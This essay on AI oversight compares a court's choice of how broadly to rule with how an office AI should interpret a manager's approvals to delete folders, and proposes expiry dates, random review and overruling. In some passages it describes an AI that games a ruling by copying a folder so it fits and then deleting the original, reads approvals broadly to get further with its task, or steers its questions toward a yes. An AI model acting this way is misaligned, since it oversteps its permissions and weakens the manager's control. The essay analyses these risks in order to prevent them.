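Suppose the court finds it unreasonable for a factory to run twelve hours a day. It then knows that longer hours are unreasonable too, and a narrow opinion in Parameswaran's sense settles only the cases whose correct result the court now knows. A broad opinion also settles some cases whose correct result is still uncertain, for example by banning anything over nine hours. If ten hours would have been reasonable, the law now wrongly bans it.

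The narrow opinion also has a drawback, because it leaves firms unsure whether they may run for ten hours. Some may avoid doing so even if it would benefit everyone. If firms avoid the doubtful range, no case about it reaches the court for the judges to learn from. Parameswaran concludes that the law eventually settles because firms no longer have an incentive to make controversial choices. The settled law can still be uncertain in places, and it may produce inefficient results. Leaving a question open is worth more when the court can expect future cases to help answer it.

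Rulings can shape later cases in an office, too. If staff learn that the AI deletes folders nobody has opened for two years, they may open theirs every few months to protect them. The factor *unopened* will then be a weaker sign of whether anyone needs the files, so the manager's old rulings will be a worse guide. The AI may also adapt. If she allows it to delete only folders with a copy, it could make a folder fit her ruling by copying it to the archive, and then delete the original. She might welcome this, or she might have refused if she had known the AI would make the copy itself.

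Whether the AI learns from later cases depends on how broadly it reads the manager's rulings. When it defers to her, it finds out what she thinks. When it extends a ruling, it usually hears nothing unless someone complains, so an AI that reads her first yes very broadly could go on making the same mistake for months. The broad reading cuts off the AI's information, much as the firms' caution keeps the court from learning in Parameswaran's model.

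The argument for ruling broadly when ignorant is weaker in the office because the manager doesn't have to wait for cases. As Parameswaran notes, courts can't start policy changes and can only resolve actual disputes. A court that wants to know about noise limits must wait for a city to pass one and for somebody to challenge it. The manager can ask herself what she would say about a folder without a backup, or the AI can ask her. Either way, she gets the information without issuing a broad ruling or risking any files.

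But hypothetical cases are less informative than real ones. Callander and Clark say that common-law courts typically can't rule on hypothetical cases partly because they lack context. In their model, judges can put imaginary cases in a rough order, but often learn some important detail only by hearing the case itself. The manager may say that she would delete any folder nobody had opened for five years, but then want to keep the first one she sees because she recognises its name.

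Yan's participants give a rough idea of the gap. Among those who approved each action, about a quarter of the outcomes differed from the preferences they had stated beforehand. If a quarter of the manager's hypothetical answers were wrong in the same way, r would be 25%, and relying on such an answer would improve on the AI's own guess only when its doubt was above 25%. For a valuable folder, the AI would do better to ask again when the real case arrived.

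The AI also can't pose a hypothetical about a fact that neither it nor the manager has imagined. Real cases can reveal such facts, but only if she sees some of them. So before the AI deletes folders that it believes her rulings already settle, it has reason to show her a few of them, chosen at random.

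## Who should set the reach of a ruling, the overseer or the AI?

Sunstein advises the judge who writes a ruling. She can choose her words, leave hard questions for later and say how little she means to settle. The office AI acts after the manager has ruled, so it can only decide how to interpret what she said.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that people who try to regulate the future have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Caputo thinks the designers of AI share them. On Monday the manager had both, because she didn't know which folders would turn up and hadn't decided what she wanted for folders unlike the one on her screen. By Tuesday the AI has the new folder open, so most of the ignorance of fact has gone, but only the manager can decide what she wants for it.

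### A limit that later judges read past

Whoever writes a ruling can limit its reach, but its readers decide what effect the limit has. In December 2000, in *Bush v. Gore*, the US Supreme Court ended a recount of Florida's votes for president, which left George W. Bush the winner. Some Florida counties had counted a vote only if light came through the hole in the punch card, while others using the same kind of card accepted a dent. The Court held that this treated voters unequally, and added that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances".

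Ohio State University's *Bush v. Gore and equal protection* (2020) reports that O'Connor insisted on the sentence limiting the ruling's reach. Critics took it as an admission that the justices didn't believe their own principle. A kinder explanation is that she was being cautious, as usual, in a field the Court didn't know. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does Bush v. Gore Have Precedential Value?*, Chad Flanders, then a law student at Yale, found the opinion unpersuasive but thought its limit no different from those in many other Supreme Court opinions.

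The limit didn't stop a federal appeals court from using a broad version of the holding to let a challenge to Ohio's election law go ahead. Soon after, in 2008, The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, compared that version with a narrow one that also describes what the Court said. On the narrow version, a court that supervises a statewide recount can't have local officials use new and vague standards that treat similar ballots differently. On the broad version, a state that has granted an equal vote can't later value one person's vote over another's by arbitrary treatment.

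Other lower courts have applied *Bush v. Gore* to provisional and absentee ballots. Mother Jones (2025) reports that a federal judge cited it prominently in May 2025 when he ruled for overseas military and civilian voters whose ballots a losing candidate in North Carolina had challenged. The candidate's side had argued that the case covered only recounts.

According to an article on SCOTUSblog, the case established no proposition that later cases have followed. That was a fair description of the Supreme Court's later cases, but it doesn't fit those of the lower courts. By September 2020, the Supreme Court had cited the decision once, in a dissent and on a different point.

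One reason so many judges disregarded that sentence is that the Court's reasoning covered cases outside the limit it set. A voter whose absentee ballot would have counted in the next county has much the same complaint as a voter in Florida, and telling her that the justices weren't thinking about her doesn't answer it. The sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that the principle stops at recounts, or only that the justices hadn't looked any further. A judge with a new case has to choose between these readings because she can't send the question back to the justices.

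The AI can check its reading of the ruling with the manager. If she says, "Yes, it's backed up, but I only mean this one," the AI can apply the ruling to that folder alone and use the reason to help decide what to ask her next. It doesn't need to work out whether she was refusing other folders or just hadn't thought about them.

An AI trained to finish its tasks also has a stake in how it reads a ruling, since a broad reading lets it get further. In North Carolina, each side argued for the reading that let it win, but a judge with no stake in the election chose between them. The AI makes that choice itself, like a litigant deciding its own case. This is a strong reason for it to treat any limit the manager has set as binding, more strictly than American judges treated O'Connor's.

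### Four ways to say yes

How much the AI has to fill in depends on how much the manager says. The table uses the eight factors and 256 kinds of folder from the earlier example. The counts for the first and last rulings use the result model, the narrowest of the formal readings, and the count for the second uses the reason model.

| Form of ruling | What the manager says on Monday | Kinds settled, of 256 |
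|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Yes." | 4 |
| Verdict with a reason | "Yes, it's backed up." | 16 |
| Verdict with a stated reach | "Yes, and delete any folder of my team's that's backed up, unless it's under legal hold or somebody wants it." | 16 |
| Verdict with answers to variants | "Yes. Yes even if another project uses the files. No if there's no copy. No if there's a legal hold." | 56 |

Sunstein calls the first form *full particularity*, where people agree on a result without giving a reason. His standard example is a jury, which announces its verdict without explaining it. The law gives that verdict no reach, so it doesn't bind later juries. Lawyers study past jury awards to forecast the next one, but no judge has to follow them. An AI could likewise treat a manager's one-click yes as evidence about the manager that helps it choose its questions, but as authority for very little.

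Any reason is more general than the result it supports, so a manager who gives one also says something about other folders, even if she doesn't mean to. That is how the reasoning in *Bush v. Gore* came to be used in later cases. If the manager states how far her ruling reaches, she sets the boundary herself. Her boundary can also be narrower than any the AI would infer. "Just this one" settles no later folder, while the result model would still have settled four kinds.

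The second and third rulings in the table each settle 16 kinds of folder, but they share only eight. The other eight that the stated reach covers are folders with files that another project uses. The manager didn't mention linked files, but her instruction, read literally, covers them. Under the reason model the AI would have stopped, because *linked* is a factor against deletion that Monday's folder didn't have. When the manager states the reach, the AI doesn't have to guess what she meant, but anything she overlooked is still a problem.

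Answers to variants do best on this count. The extra yes raises the number of approved kinds from four to eight, and the two refusals settle 48 kinds, even though the AI reads each answer as narrowly as possible. The three extra answers would take the manager about six minutes at the usual rate, and probably less, because she is already looking at the folder. But she is only imagining the variants, and answers about imagined cases are less reliable than answers about real ones.

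### Once, for this session, always

Few existing systems ask for any of this. Coding agents typically give the user a short menu for allowing an action once, for the session or always. Claude Code's documentation has described "don't ask again" as permanent for a given shell command in a given project, but as lasting only until the end of the session for file edits.

Menus like these limit a ruling's reach by time and place but do little to limit it by the facts. Suppose the office AI offered the same three choices for deleting old folders. "Once" would cover only Monday's folder. "Always" would cover all 256 kinds of folder, including the 128 under legal hold. "For this session" would cover the same 256 kinds until the manager went home. She would have no button for "as long as there's a copy", the only condition she cared about. Some tools let people write finer rules by hand, but users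 who approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to write one.

In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on scope to its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The section calls for an agreed scope of autonomy whenever a model acts on its own. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval. It must also include a timer or equivalent, so that the activity ends unless someone renews it.

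The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution pays more attention to who gave the approval. If another AI relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. Authority can't grow as it is passed down a chain of agents. Claude should also check important approvals against what else it knows, especially when the action would be harmful or irreversible.

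Both sets of rules would make the office AI safer, but they don't specify whether an approval given on Monday covers a folder the AI comes to on Tuesday.

The Oversight Board's charter comes closer to answering that question, because it gives one ruling two reaches. When the Board decides that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. If Meta then finds identical content with parallel context, it has to consider whether applying the decision there too is technically and operationally feasible. The charter goes further for the Board's own later cases, where earlier decisions are highly persuasive whenever the facts, the policies or other factors are substantially similar.

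So the Board's ruling reaches less far when Meta applies it than when the Board does. This division is sensible because the Board can look at a similar case and change its mind, while Meta's software will repeat a decision thousands of times. In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, the software compared pictures without looking at the context at all. The office could do the same. The AI would reuse a ruling only for folders that match in every listed respect, and the manager could apply her old rulings as loosely as she liked when a new question reached her.

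### Asking about the neighbours

Most overseers won't think of variants unprompted, so someone has to supply them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed an early plan for this in *Case Repositories*. They wanted to guide AI with judged cases as well as general principles, and they tried the process on requests for legal advice.

They began with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts named the facts that would change how an AI should respond, such as where the company operates, whether children play the games and whether advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 then wrote versions of each question that varied one of these facts. For example, the advertisers collect nothing in one version, collect data for themselves in another, and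 share it with the company in a third. In the last step, members of the public would rate five possible kinds of response to each version, from a refusal to specific advice, and fix any version that made no sense.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that a case makes a poor precedent if people don't much care about the outcome or if it leaves out a key detail. An AI that collects rulings could use the same test. If a manager shrugs and says "I suppose so" about one folder, the AI shouldn't treat her answer as a policy for later cases.

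If all 33 questions had five dimensions like the example, and GPT-4 wrote three versions along each, people would have 495 cases to judge. Covering every combination of three settings on five dimensions would take 243 cases per question, or 8,019 in total. Changing one fact at a time is more feasible, but it misses facts that matter only in combination, such as client letters that have no backup.

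Caputo discusses this proposal in his essay, written in the spring of 2024, and has since begun collaborating with the team. He likes the use of cases but objects to having experts choose the dimensions. He argues that this narrows the range of meanings before anyone else has a say and leaves people with other views of what matters unheard. He also complains that the process doesn't specify how a model will extrapolate from the stored cases to a new one.

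In Caputo's alternative, people deliberate about concrete things an AI might do, and their decisions and reasons become "fixed points" that guide its later behaviour. A language model then generates cases that resemble a fixed point in various ways. People decide those too, and their decisions influence which cases the model generates next. Nobody specifies beforehand which similarities matter. Caputo expects some sense of them to develop as the decisions build up, much as Sunstein expects low-level principles to develop from settled judgments.

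Caputo suggests attaching this to a 2023 Anthropic exercise in which about a thousand people proposed and voted on principles for an AI, ending up with 75. A participant who chose "fairness" would also see sample cases and judge whether each was fair. If a case touched several principles, people who had chosen different ones would all judge it. If they agreed on the outcome, the model would have an incompletely theorized agreement to work from. That would suit a board whose members vote the same way for different reasons.

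Caputo's approach gives the overseers more control over reach than any menu does, since they see the neighbouring cases and decide them. But even without the experts, the dimensions still have to be chosen. A folder differs from other folders in countless ways, and a model that generates "similar" ones has to vary some facts and keep others fixed, a choice that then depends on its training. Caputo warns elsewhere in the essay that a vague principle leaves a model to fill in the meaning from its training data, and "similar" is very vague. The experts' list may have been biased, but it was written down, so others could dispute it.

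The simplest fix is to let overseers add items to the list and remove them, whoever drafts it first. In the office, the manager could tell the AI to stop asking about folder sizes and start asking about clients who have complained. Caputo says only experiments will show which of his suggestions improve alignment, and when he wrote, the case repositories team had not yet trained a model on its cases.

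### Questions that steer the answer

Whoever writes the variants has some power over the answers. The versions that GPT-4 produced for the mobile game company show how easily this happens. The owner originally asked what the legal strategy should "include, consider, or be". All three versions were supposed to change only what the advertisers do with data, but each also changed the question to one about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. If a rater thought a cautious response fitted the new version better, the reason might be that the question now mentioned these concerns, rather than anything the advertisers did.

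The order of cases can also change people's verdicts, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* when they showed people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Professional philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a serious concern for any scheme that builds principles from rulings. A manager who first hears about a harmless duplicate may approve the next three folders more readily than one who first hears about a lost contract.

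An AI could do all this without meaning to manipulate anyone. If training rewards it for clearing folders, it may drift towards wording that gets a yes. The firm can make that harder by having a separate system, which isn't rewarded for clearing folders, write the questions. It can also shuffle their order, or put the same variants to two people in opposite orders and throw out the answers that differ, because an answer that depends on the order shouldn't be used to settle later cases. A simpler check is to ask the same person both "May I delete this?" and "Should I keep this?", since a yes to both shows that they haven't decided.

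These precautions require extra questions, so they make sense for rulings the AI will reuse hundreds of times, but not for one that covers a single folder.

### The fact nobody put in a variant

However good the variants are, some folder will have a feature that the manager, the experts and the model all failed to imagine. This is Hart's first handicap, and more preparation on Monday would not remove it, but the AI will at least be able to read the folder when it turns up.

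That suggests that, for permissions, the manager's words should set an outer limit, which the AI may stop short of but never go past. In the example, she forgot about linked files when she stated how far her permission reached. If the AI finds a backed-up folder from her team that another project depends on, her words cover it, but the AI should still ask. In the table, the AI acts freely on eight of the sixteen kinds and checks before acting on the other eight. If she then says that linked files don't bother her, her stated limit was right and the AI can act on everything within it.

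An AI with permission to stop short might do so all the time, which would waste the half-hour the overseer spent carefully drafting her rule. The reason model offers a workable test, under which the AI should stop only for a fact that counts against the action and that she hasn't addressed. For example, the fact that a folder was opened last week doesn't qualify if she deliberately left "unopened" out of her rule. The AI should also tell her which fact made it stop, so that one answer from her settles the whole group.

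This arrangement isn't minimalism in Sunstein's sense, because a manager can give her ruling as wide a reach as she likes and the limit is on the AI's freedom to extend it. Her prohibitions need the opposite treatment. The AI can ask whether a ban extends further than its words, but it can't decide alone that the ban covers less.

### Letting go of old rulings

Fixed points can turn out to be wrong, or right only for a time. Caputo remarks that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion, has not proved to be a fixed point, since the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. The reasons for an office ruling can stop applying much sooner. If the firm changes its backup provider, for example, "it's backed up" no longer means what it meant on Monday. In Caputo's scheme, an early decision also influences which cases people see next, so an early mistake can affect the evidence that might have exposed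 it.

An expiry date is the protection that takes the least effort. If the AI holds 80 rulings, the manager needs 160 minutes to renew them all. She does this once a quarter if rulings lapse after 90 days, but every week if they lapse after a week, in which case the rulings save her much less time. A sensible date would depend on what the ruling permits, and rulings that allow irreversible deletions would expire sooner.

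Legal history gives mixed evidence on whether expiry works. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules, and this requirement would expire unless Congress renewed it. The deadlines made Congress vote again in 1982 and 2006, but both times it kept a formula that relied on election data from 1972 and earlier. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013.

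O'Connor tried a softer kind of expiry in her 2003 opinion on the University of Michigan's law school, where she wrote that the Court expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. The Court effectively ended them after 20, and the justices disagreed about what her sentence had meant. As with *Bush v. Gore*, later readers decided how far the opinion reached.

A manager who faces 80 renewals in a row will probably approve them with little thought, as Congress does. The AI can give her a reason to think by showing what it did under each ruling. For example, it could follow "Renew permission 14?" with "Under this permission I deleted 212 folders, and colleagues asked for three of them back."

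Reviewing the AI's extensions catches bad rulings between renewals. Suppose the AI has misread a ruling, every extension of it is wrong, and the manager checks one extension in ten at random. After the AI has used the ruling 40 times, the chance that she has seen at least one mistake is over 98%. After five uses it is only 41%. If she recognises just half the mistakes she sees, the figures drop to 87% and 23%. Review therefore works best on the rulings the AI uses most, which are also the most likely to harden. But even a manager who recognises every mistake she sees will let through an average of nine wrong deletions before she checks one, so the folders need to be recoverable until then.

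Once someone finds a mistake, they also have to trace it to its source and correct its other effects. In the Colombian case, reviewers reversed nearly every removal that users appealed, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. To avoid that, the AI has to record which ruling it relied on for each action. When the manager reverses a deletion, the AI can then use the record to find the ruling behind it and every other folder deleted under that ruling.

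She then needs the power to overrule, and Caputo asks for something similar at the level of society. He wants people to deliberate on how models draw analogies, much as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's decision. Courts learn from such a law that they extrapolated wrongly, and they can extrapolate from the correction in later cases. Congress is often slow to act, however. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had complained too late about years of unequal pay, and Congress changed the rule in 2009. Two decisions from 1999 and 2002 that narrowed the legal meaning of disability stood until 2008. The manager can overrule the AI in seconds once she knows that something is wrong.

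But an overruling is also a ruling, so someone must set its reach. Suppose the overseer restores a linked folder and says, "You shouldn't have deleted that." She might be withdrawing Monday's permission altogether, adding an exception for linked files, or objecting only to the deletion of that folder because she was working on it. The narrow reading is the most dangerous here, though it is normally the cautious one, because it lets the AI keep deleting everything else. The AI should ask which she meant and suspend the permission until she answers.
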